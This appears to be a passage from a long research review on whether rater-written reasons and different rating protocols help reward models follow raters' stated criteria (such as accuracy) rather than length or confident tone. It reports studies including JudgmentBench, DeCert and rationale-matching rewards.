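In the Everest case, the first term trains the model to call B more accurate, and the second trains it to choose B, as the label alone would. If raters write "more accurate" about nearly every response they choose, the phrase adds no information to the label. If they also tend to choose long responses, the model will learn to call long responses accurate, and a developer who read its reasons would think the model had checked the facts.

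A more specific reason would identify something the model could find in the text. Another rater might have noticed the mistake, chosen A and written that 85 °C is too high. With enough reasons like that, the model could learn to check figures, and might then choose A here despite the first rater's label. It would have to learn this from such reasons, because the first rater's reason doesn't suggest that B is wrong.

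Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried this method on NVIDIA's 2024 dataset. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons in which the better response is known.

| What the model learned to do | Overall score | Difficult chat | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response (standard Bradley–Terry training) | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
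| Score each response (best version) | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |
| Read both responses and name the better one | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Read both, write a rater's reasons, then name the better one | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| No further training | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |

The model trained to write raters' reasons did worse than every scoring model, but the reasons explain only part of the difference. Switching to a model that reads both responses together lowered performance by 1.5 points compared with standard Bradley–Terry training, and adding the reasons lowered it by another 1.9. Most of that further drop came from maths and code, where the model ended up slightly worse than before training. The reasons helped a little in difficult chat, where the task is to tell a great answer from a good one.

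Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a model learns why a response is better more effectively on its own than from human explanations. They also note that their raters wrote free-form explanations about general requests, which may not prepare a model well to judge a proof or a program. Training on up to three raters' reasons for each pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1, mostly through gains on difficult chat. The dataset had under 7,000 pairs, and the researchers caution that more data or more structured reasons could change the result.

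### Reasons written by a model

Collecting reasons from people is expensive, so other researchers have used language models to generate them. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds such explanations to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. The researchers told a language model which response had won and had it explain why. They then added the log-probability of the explanation to the usual DPO objective, so that the assistant is also trained to explain each label.

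On the Orca dataset, a model trained with explanations on 3,000 preference pairs beat its starting model about 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to do as well. With more data, the model trained with explanations won more than 66% of the time. Its answers were less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO, and it scored slightly higher on a trivia test (35.7% against 34.9%).

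The Orca labels did not favour length, since the preferred responses averaged 784 characters and the rejected ones 978, so the shorter answers do not show that length bias was corrected. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the explanations mentioned conciseness. On UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses were longer, the explanations also shortened the assistant's answers by about a third. Some of this preference for brevity may therefore have come from the model that wrote the explanations rather than from whoever made the labels.

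To test whether the content of the explanations mattered, Just and colleagues shuffled them between pairs. An assistant trained on the shuffled explanations lost 99% of its contests with one trained on the originals. One trained on explanations with reversed meanings lost 87%. Mismatched or reversed explanations do harm, but these tests can't distinguish the real reason for a label from a plausible invention. General explanations, which often mentioned clarity or directness, worked faster than detailed ones.

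The paper's mathematical argument has a similar gap. The paper proves that reasons can reduce the data needed if the reason and the label each nearly determine the other. A reason such as "B is better because it is better" fully meets both conditions but provides no information about how to judge a new pair. The proof also applies to a model that sees the reason when it predicts the label, whereas a reward model judging new responses has no rater's reason to read.

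*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether reasons protect against style bias. The researchers trained a model, Con-J, on its own reasons. For each pair of outputs, a base model wrote eight judgments, which the researchers sorted by whether the verdict matched the human label. They also gave the model both the right verdict and the wrong one, and had it write a judgment to fit each. Training then favoured the judgments that matched the label over those that did not.

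On ordinary data, writing reasons did not cause the drop in performance that NVIDIA's researchers had found. Con-J matched human labels on 72.4% of text-writing comparisons, against 69.4% for a scoring model trained on the same labels. On maths and code, the two models were within a point.

Ye and colleagues tested for bias using maths problems where the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. In a chosen share of the training pairs, they had GPT-4o either make the format of the correct answer more conversational and that of the wrong answer more formal, or lengthen the correct answer by repeating it in other words. They then tested the models on problems with these cues reversed. A version trained without reasons did significantly worse than Con-J once the format cue appeared in more than 20% of training pairs, or the length cue in more than 33%. On unaltered problems, the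 two did about equally well.

So reasons helped the model ignore style when the labels were right and style merely accompanied the right answer. In every training pair the other answer was wrong, which gave a true reason for the verdict. The Everest label has no such reason. Con-J would count a judgment that called B accurate as a good example and one that spotted the wrong temperature as a bad one. Telling the model that B won and asking it to justify that verdict would also produce an argument for B, regardless of the facts.

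A model's written reason may have little to do with its verdict, even when the verdict is right. One problem was to work out how many metres a day soldiers had to lay to finish a 2,000-metre line in two more days, after averaging 350 metres a day for the first three. Con-J correctly preferred the answer of 475 metres to one of 700, but it described the wrong answer as "straightforward and accurate" and did not mention its arithmetic mistake. GPT-4o's ratings suggest that as training went on, Con-J's reasons became more correct but agreed less with its verdicts. Ye and colleagues suspect this happened because only the verdict determined which judgments counted as good.

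### Rewarding reasons that match a rater's

Developers can instead let the model write its own reasons and reward it when they match a rater's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did this with NVIDIA's newer dataset. Most of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They used GPT-5 to turn the raters' comments on each pair into a list of specific points. The reward model then lists its own reasons, starting with the most important, and gives a verdict. Its reward is

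R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. R_rationale is a measure from search engines called average precision:

R_rationale = (1/n) × Σ P(k) × m(k)

where n is the number of human reasons, m(k) is 1 if the model's kth reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the model's first k reasons that match. Each human reason can be matched only once. If there are three human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match, R_rationale is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If its third and fourth match instead, the figure is (1/3 + 2/4)/3, or 0.28, so the model does better by putting the raters' reasons first.

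Suppose the Everest rater had complained more specifically, saying falsely that A gave the wrong temperature and correctly that A didn't explain the effect of air pressure. The next table shows the reward for each of four possible judgments, first with both complaints on the list and then after a fact-check removes the false one.

| What the model writes | Both complaints on the list | False complaint removed |
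|---|---|---|
| A is better because B's temperature is wrong | 0 | 0 |
| B is better because A's temperature is wrong and A explains nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| B is better because A explains nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| B is better because it is more detailed | 0 | 0 |

With both complaints on the list, the model gets the highest reward by repeating the rater's mistake. It learns to cite accuracy, an approved reason, for a verdict that B's length or air of expertise produced. With the false complaint removed, it gets the highest reward by giving the honest reason, that B explains more. It gets no reward for choosing A in either case, because R_outcome is then zero. The formula can therefore improve the reasons given for a biased label but can't correct the label itself.

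If the rater had written only "more accurate", GPT-5 would have followed its instructions to discard the remark as vague, and there would have been no human reason to match. A pair also has no effect if none of the model's judgments matches a human reason. The model writes eight judgments per pair and learns from the differences between their rewards, so when all eight earn zero, it learns nothing from that label. The formula may therefore filter out some labels that raters could not justify, although Wang, Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

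They compared this reward with one based on the verdict alone, using the same data and training procedure. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and avoid being swayed by differences in style. JudgeBench tests reward models on difficult questions of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Model and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
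| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The gains are 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench and 6 to 9 on JudgeBench. When the researchers used the larger models to train assistants, the model rewarded for reasons also produced the higher-scoring assistant. That assistant scored 69.1 on creative writing requests, compared with 62.0 for the verdict-only version. On a set of difficult requests, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

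Wang, Liu and colleagues also measured rationale consistency, the average share of the human reasons that the model's list recovers. It was 0.25 before training, 0.21 after training on verdicts alone, and 0.37 after training on verdicts and reasons. None of the 19 leading models they tested scored much above 0.4. On creative writing judged by different raters, consistency fell from 0.24 to 0.17 after training on verdicts alone, while training on verdicts and reasons gave 0.25, barely above the untrained model's score.

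Training on verdicts alone also changed the kind of reasons the model gave. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and remarks about format, length or tone became more common. Wang, Liu and colleagues think that the model often picked a response first and then praised it. That is plausible, but the form of a written reason is weak evidence of whether the decision came first.

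With the reward for reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. But GPT-5 was told to keep only points about problems or errors, so the model could get little reward for praising a response and much more for listing faults. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than the rise to 62% in the verdict-only model, which was not influenced by any list of faults.

### Whether the reasons caused the labels

The benchmark gains don't show that the reward model has learned why raters chose as they did, as one of the paper's own examples illustrates. A user asked for advertisements for something called Tips that included the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100. Raters preferred Response B. The human list has four points: Response A omitted the name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance.

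OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B but matched none of the four points. It praised B's emoji and the heading that promised ads "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether A's ads were too long. The larger o3 matched three points and scored 75%. But one of the three was that B was missing an idea. That point earns the same credit as the others, although it is a fault in B and so can't be a reason for choosing it.

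GPT-5 also makes each list by merging what three raters wrote, including their separate feedback on each response, and dropping points on which they conflict. The result is a useful list of faults, but possibly no single rater had all of them in mind when choosing.

If raters always chose the longer response and then searched the shorter one for a fault to write down, the faults would still be real. A model rewarded for finding them would get better at finding faults, and it would improve on JudgeBench just as it would if the faults had decided the choices. The gains therefore show that human reasons are useful for a reward model to learn, whether or not those reasons caused the labels.

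The studies that used model-written reasons support this reading. In Just and colleagues' experiment, a model wrote each explanation after learning which response had won. These explanations improved training even though they cannot have influenced the labels. The experiment with swapped responses showed that raters, too, can write fluent reasons for choices they never made. None of these training studies corrected a cited fault to see whether raters' choices changed.

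### Which reasons are worth learning

If human reasons are useful because they point to real faults, it makes sense to keep the ones that cite evidence. This filtering may be why Wang, Liu and colleagues succeeded where NVIDIA's researchers had failed. They used GPT-5 to drop comments such as "The response is perfectly helpful" and keep ones that named a missing keyword or an unsupported claim. A model has to find something in the text to write the second kind of comment, whereas it can write the first without reading either response.

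The two projects also differed in their data, base models and training methods. One trained its model to imitate human wording, while the other let its model use its own words and rewarded it for the content. Neither trained the same model on filtered and unfiltered reasons, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the filter.

An older study, *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021), found that selecting good rationales can help less than expected. It used a different kind of rationale, passages that people had marked as the basis for an answer. On one reading test, a model answered 74% of questions correctly when it saw only the marked passages, compared with 68% when it saw the whole text. Of the 26% it got wrong with only the passages, it would have answered about a quarter correctly with the whole text.

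When Carton and colleagues trained only on passages that led the model to the right answer, accuracy did not improve on one test and fell slightly on two others, possibly because less training data remained. Filtering reasons by whether they cite evidence is a different criterion, but these results suggest that discarding poor reasons can lower accuracy.

Evidence-based filtering can also keep claims that are specific but false. If a rater wrote "A gives the wrong temperature" when the temperature was correct, the claim would probably survive unless another rater contradicted it, because GPT-5 was instructed to check claims only against the responses and the raters' feedback.

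The filter may also discard raters' most honest reasons. If a rater writes "I just liked how B looked", GPT-5 would drop the remark as subjective. The label would remain, along with any faults the rater found in A. A model trained on that record would learn to cite content to justify a choice that was based on appearance. A developer who wants to know why raters chose as they did should therefore keep the discarded reasons, even if they make poor training targets.

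### Checking reasons without human ones

Rewarding good arguments may not require human-written reasons. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe DeCert, which gives each written reason three scores from 0 to 1. Soundness measures whether the reason's claims follow from the evidence it cites. Coverage measures whether the reason addresses the important differences between the responses, which another language model lists without seeing the reason or the verdict. Decision support measures whether the verified claims favour the verdict, given fixed weights for criteria such as correctness and clarity.

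The overall quality, Q, is the geometric mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a Q of 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63. DeCert then ranks the judgments by

total = (O + λQ) / (1 + λ)

where O is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is between 0 and 1. In the Everest case, with λ at 0.5, a flawless argument for A would score 0.33 and a worthless argument for B 0.67. DeCert therefore can't overrule a wrong label either.

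DeCert's advantage is on pairs where every sampled judgment agrees with the label. Training on verdicts can't distinguish between these judgments, but DeCert can train the model to prefer the better-argued ones. If all the judgments had chosen B, it should favour one that praised the explanation of air pressure over one that called the temperature correct.

DeCert raised RM-Bench scores from 63.3 to 67.0 for a small Llama model and from 73.5 to 76.2 for a small Qwen model, compared with training on verdicts from the same data. On JudgeBench, where a model had to choose correctly with the responses in both orders, scores rose from 39.1 to 42.6 for the Llama model and from 48.3 to 52.0 for the Qwen model.

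DeCert's reasons also matched the human lists better after training, though the training used no human reasons. Agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.26 on the measure that Wang, Liu and colleagues used as a reward. People and a well-trained model can evidently arrive at similar lists because they are describing the same faults, so a match is poor evidence that the model has learned how raters decide.

Sun and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 1,000 pairs, one that a model writing stock phrases would fail. They edited one response slightly to change an important issue, for example by removing a fault, and checked whether the model's reason changed with it. After training, the Llama model updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. In 11.1% of cases, down from 34.0%, it repeated a claim that was no longer true.

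The test still concerns what the model writes. Sun and colleagues say they have not shown that the reasons reflect how the model reaches its verdict. A language model wrote the rubrics, so the standards are not the raters' own. For general requests, the rubric gives correctness and following instructions a weight of 30% each. DeCert may produce better arguments for a developer's purposes without establishing what the raters cared about.

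### Letting people edit what a model infers

Developers can also use a rationale to restrict which of a reward model's weights a label changes. Suppose the model's score is a × accuracy + b × length, with both weights starting at zero, and Response B is one unit longer and one unit less accurate than A. Training on the Everest label, where the rater chose B, raises b and lowers a. If a developer accepts the rater's explanation that accuracy decided the choice and updates only a, b stays at zero but a still falls, so the model gives less accurate answers higher scores.

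Over many records, the same rule can correct a bias. For example, there might be 100 pairs in which one response is a unit more accurate and the rater cites accuracy. If the raters chose the more accurate response 70 times, the fitted weight on accuracy is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and length gets no weight, even if it swayed some of the choices. The weight on accuracy is zero if they chose that response 50 times, and negative if they chose it less often. The rule works only if raters who cite accuracy usually choose the more accurate response, which the developer has to check independently.

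Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, reverse the procedure. Their system infers a preference from a person's choice, puts it into words, and lets the person correct it. A language model first lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. After each choice, the person sees three statements about what they seem to like. In one version they can accept or remove each statement, and in another they can adjust it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

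The researchers tested this on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449, with each person making 20 choices. Using the named dimensions instead of the same number of random ones improved predictions of held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows how much people's corrections added to that.

| How people corrected the statements | Dilemmas (percentage points) | Films (percentage points) |
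|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change on a five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In three of the four conditions, people's corrections helped predict choices that the model had not used, so people evidently knew something about their preferences that 20 choices did not reveal. In the fourth, where people accepted or removed statements about films, predictions became slightly less accurate, though the decline could easily be chance. People in that condition still clearly preferred the corrected summary of their tastes to the uncorrected one, so a person's approval of such a summary is not a good test of its accuracy.

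Corrections matter most when there are few choices to learn from. The system pulls each estimated weight towards the value the person's corrections imply, using a penalty of (μ/2) × (difference)². Suppose a rater picks the longer of two otherwise equal responses 13 times in 20, but says length doesn't matter. The choices alone give length a weight of 0.62. With μ = 2, the value used in the live experiments, and no other penalty, the correction lowers the weight to 0.43. If the rater had picked the longer response 65 times in 100, the same correction would lower it only to 0.57.

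Wojtowicz and colleagues also found dimensions for language-model responses, including conciseness, structure and depth, but did not test them with people. These 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas, so the statements would leave out much of what distinguishes one response from another.

With a system like this, the Everest rater might remove the statement "You like detailed answers" and insist that accuracy was what mattered. If the rater kept choosing long answers, the correction would make the model worse at predicting those choices. The correction could still be the right instruction for training an assistant if the rater would have chosen A after learning the true temperature.

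## Whether other ways of collecting judgments narrow the gap

Developers can also change the rating task before training a reward model on the labels. They can give raters a written checklist, have them score each response separately, hire specialists, or help raters check facts. Such a change would narrow the gap if it made labels depend more on the criteria raters say they value, such as accuracy, and less on length or tone. Most trials test something slightly different, because they compare labels with answers the researchers already know and don't ask raters what they value.

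### Checklists and comparisons in legal work

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate AI responses to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through a data company, Snorkel AI. Their median experience was 10 years. The tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey, whose experts had written a rubric for each one listing what earns or loses points.

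Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses. To create known differences in quality, the researchers told it to be excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. On each task, a lawyer read three responses, one from each level, and either scored them against the rubric or compared them in pairs.

| | Rubric scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality response came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
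| Correlation with the intended ranking, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The difference looks much larger in the second row because pooling comparisons amplifies a weak tendency. If each comparison has a two-in-three chance of favouring the better response, a majority of 15 independent comparisons will favour it 91% of the time.

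The rubrics did badly mainly because responses of different quality earned the same points on about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, it gave the higher-quality response the higher score only 43% of the time, because the better responses also lost more points for faults.

Other lawyers wrote the guideline criteria that make up the rubrics, and nobody asked the 51 raters about their own priorities. The results in the table therefore suggest that lawyers who choose freely notice differences that written criteria miss, although the responses differed most obviously in length. The higher-quality response was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a rater who knew no law could have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did by always picking the longer response.

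Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers return to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent response and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, at the same lower quality setting, to a target length of

new length = 2 × (length of excellent response) − (length of original weaker response)

If the excellent response had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The lawyers originally chose the excellent response in 70.3% of these pairs, compared with 43.7% after the reversal.

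To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from quality and L the advantage from length, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L  and  0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent response about 57% of the time. Length accounts for roughly two-thirds of the original advantage, although the uncertainty is wide: the share left for quality could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

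The 57% is only a little above the 54.2% for rubrics, so much of direct comparison's apparent advantage may come from length. This is only a rough indication, because the 57% covers only pairs with an excellent response, and Yang and colleagues did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

The reversal also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. In the example above, the weaker response triples in length, which leaves room for much more analysis, some of which a client might need. But the original comparisons suggest that the lawyers partly used length as a shortcut. They chose the higher-quality response 64.0% of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7% when they were furthest apart. If they were rewarding the extra content, we would expect them to prefer it more strongly where there was more of it.

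Hiring specialists therefore does not remove the influence of length, and Wu and Aji's experts favoured longer answers too. Very long experience might reduce it. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice chose the higher-quality response only 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. Because the higher-quality response was nearly always the longer one, the most experienced lawyers may have been less impressed by length rather than worse at judging quality. There were only seven lawyers in that group, so the difference could easily be chance.

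### Scoring responses one at a time

A rater who sees two responses side by side may react to a difference in tone that would not affect the score of either one alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on four open models acting as judges. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, complex or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when they compared the two, but only 9% of the time when they scored each response from 1 to 7.

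Separate scoring might resist such tricks only because it is less sensitive to differences between responses. In another test, a program could verify that both responses followed all the formatting instructions in a request. The judges gave them equal scores in 85 to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also miss real faults.

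Tripathi and colleagues checked for this with responses that broke one, two or all three of the instructions. When the judges scored responses separately, the one that followed the instructions still tended to score higher, even if the faulty one sounded more assertive. Direct comparisons became much less accurate with the assertive tone added, especially when the faulty response broke only one or two instructions. These judges therefore kept to the stated criterion better when they scored responses separately.

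Nobody appears to have run the same test on people. The results for models may not carry over, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that model judges favoured flattery much more than people did. The limited evidence from people suggests the opposite. *Peering Through Preferences* describes cases in which people rated the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. These are individual examples, not a measured average, so they show only that separate scoring doesn't always protect people from surface features.

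The same researchers found that people's ratings and direct choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons, including cases where only one method gave a tie. Two random picks among "first", "second" and "equal" would disagree 67% of the time. The evaluation method also affected which assistant looked better. When people compared responses directly, an assistant tuned on comparisons gained 11.2 percentage points over its starting model, and one tuned on ratings gained 5.3. When people rated responses separately, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer therefore can't show that one method is better by testing the resulting assistant with that same method.

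In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students each rated 80 responses from Anthropic's dataset from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Two students gave the same verdict (one response, the other, or neither) in 59% of direct comparisons and in 54% of comparisons inferred from their ratings. This gives little support to the common belief that people find comparisons easier to agree on than ratings.

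Students' ratings matched their own direct comparisons only 60% of the time, and in 12% of cases students favoured one response in the rating task and the other in the comparison. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. But students who were merely inconsistent would produce the same result. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to give students the same task twice and check how often their answers matched. They also did not measure length, tone or accuracy, so their data can't show which task brings labels closer to what raters say they value.

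### Help with checking facts

Rewording the question cannot help a rater who doesn't know which response is right. Wang and colleagues' form for NVIDIA's newer dataset has separate boxes for incorrect information, missing information and ignored requirements. Separate boxes are useful because raters' remarks about "correctness" often mix falsehood with incompleteness. But a rater who doesn't notice an error, like many of Wu and Aji's crowdworkers, will leave the box for incorrect information empty.

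Better information can help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. A model that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

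The researchers then gave people different amounts of the model's work on the difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, which implies that people were right on roughly 85% of those sentences. When people also saw the model's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the model too much. As raters became more skilled with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the aids that steered them more strongly did harm.

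*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found that suggested answers can mislead raters. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, reasoning, deception and other safety-relevant topics. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In another, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

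Neither aid changed overall accuracy much. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, raters' accuracy was 20.6% with the list, compared with 36.7% without it. The figures for Gemini's aid were similar. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with the list, which Sonnet had written without searching the web.

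When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time on two of the datasets, which is worse than picking at random. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not establish cause, but the pattern agrees with what Jain and colleagues found. Raters do better with evidence they can weigh for themselves than with answers that sound plausible.

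A rater who relies on a model's verdict may pass the model's mistakes into preference labels as human judgments. However, both studies asked people what was correct, not which response they preferred. Nobody appears to have tested whether raters who receive good evidence then give accuracy more weight in their overall preference. It seems likely, since they can at least tell which response is accurate, but they could still prefer longer responses.

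### Which standard training should follow

Even with better rating tasks, raters will sometimes choose an output that doesn't best fit their stated criteria. The developer then has to decide whether to follow their choices or their criteria.

One answer is to follow raters' choices rather than their stated values. Someone who picks a response with a table has seen that table, unlike someone filling in a survey. Surveys can also omit relevant attributes, as PRISM's omitted length. A developer who removed every effect of length because the survey left it out would be ignoring the participants who had asked for longer responses. Even criteria written by experts can be incomplete, as the many tied scores in the legal study suggest.

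This argument is convincing when a choice reflects taste, but much weaker when it depends on a belief, because a person who picks a false response they think is true has not shown that they prefer false responses.

The best reason to follow raters' stated criteria instead of their labels is that raters would presumably take back some of their choices if they understood what drove them. For example, a rater might pick a response with the wrong dose of a medicine because it sounds confident, then reject it once someone explained the mistake. But a rater who learned that they had picked a response because it had a table might just say that they like tables. On this view, correcting for a confident tone does not impose the developer's values on raters, since accuracy is the raters' own standard.

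The argument depends on a prediction about which influences raters would disown, and nobody appears to have tested it by showing raters what had swayed them and letting them choose again. Stated criteria also have problems, because raters may repeat the guidelines or say what sounds respectable, and "accuracy matters most" doesn't help them choose between two accurate responses.

A third approach is to ask what the label is for, using Coyne's distinction between extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence and exercising authority. Each role calls for different raters and a different response when they disagree.

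| Role of the raters | Suitable raters | Meaning of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Noise |
| Provide evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | A sign that some raters are wrong |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Part of what the designers want to learn |
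| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | A real difference to settle fairly |

Coyne argues that developers should use different procedures for different qualities. Raters should provide evidence about whether a dose is correct, which does not depend on anyone's opinion, and about whether a community finds a phrase offensive. For political controversies, Coyne favours giving a representative group real authority. For style, such as an excited or neutral tone, designers may follow their own judgment, because no answer is objectively correct and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product addresses people. Designers may also want evidence of what customers like.

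Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose. For example, a developer who wants raters to represent the public should not remove those who disagree with the company. Coyne does not settle how to weigh the separate qualities when they conflict, but points out that an overall preference label already reflects some weighting of them, even though nobody decided what it should be.

How much weight statements and choices deserve depends on the raters' role. If raters are extending the designers' judgment, the final standard is the designers' instructions, not the raters' survey answers or tastes. If raters are providing evidence about facts, the standard is the truth, and a choice counts for little when the rater had no way to check the facts. If raters have authority, the standard is harder to settle, because people can exercise authority through a considered statement or a vote. Coyne mentions the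 philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives with juries, whose verdicts deserve respect partly because they track the truth. If that comparison holds, raters with authority should at least see the relevant evidence before they choose.

### Formatting and false confidence

Two cases show how the answers can differ. In the first, two responses contain the same correct information, one as a paragraph and the other as a list, and the rater picks the list. In the second, a user again asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. One response correctly gives the answer as probably about 70 °C, and the other gives 85 °C without hedging. The rater says that accuracy comes first but picks the 85 °C response.

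| Standard | List or paragraph | Confident error or cautious truth |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice | Reward the list | Reward the error |
| Follow the stated priority | No preference | Reward the truth |
| Decide by the label's purpose | Let the designers decide, perhaps with evidence of users' tastes | Reward the truth |

Choosing the list doesn't contradict the rater's priority, because the two responses are equally accurate. A developer can reward that choice without overruling anything the rater said. In the Everest case, the choice conflicts with both the rater's priority and the facts. The only reason to reward the error is that somebody chose it, and the best argument for following choices doesn't apply because it concerns taste.

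Readers may prefer a longer response because they want more detail, just as they may want a list, but length can also make a response seem more trustworthy than it is, as a confident tone can. The length reversal in *JudgmentBench* does not distinguish between these two effects. To distinguish between them, a developer would have to find out whether raters still prefer the longer response once they know which claims are true.

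Penalising all confident wording would also be a mistake, because such wording is useful when the model is right. A developer who can check answers could instead penalise each response by (c − x)², where c is the confidence it expresses, from 0 to 1, and x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For questions that a model answers correctly 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.30 if it always sounds certain, 0.25 if it expresses 50% confidence, and 0.21 if it expresses 70%. The average penalty is lowest when the model's expressed confidence matches its accuracy, regardless of the tone raters prefer.

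A legitimate taste can still cause problems if training exaggerates it, as it can with length. When raters provide evidence about a community's preferences, Coyne recommends keeping the proportions instead of reducing them to a majority verdict, but that alone would not prevent the exaggeration. To serve people who don't want lists, the developer would also have to limit how strongly training optimizes for the reward, or let users choose the format.
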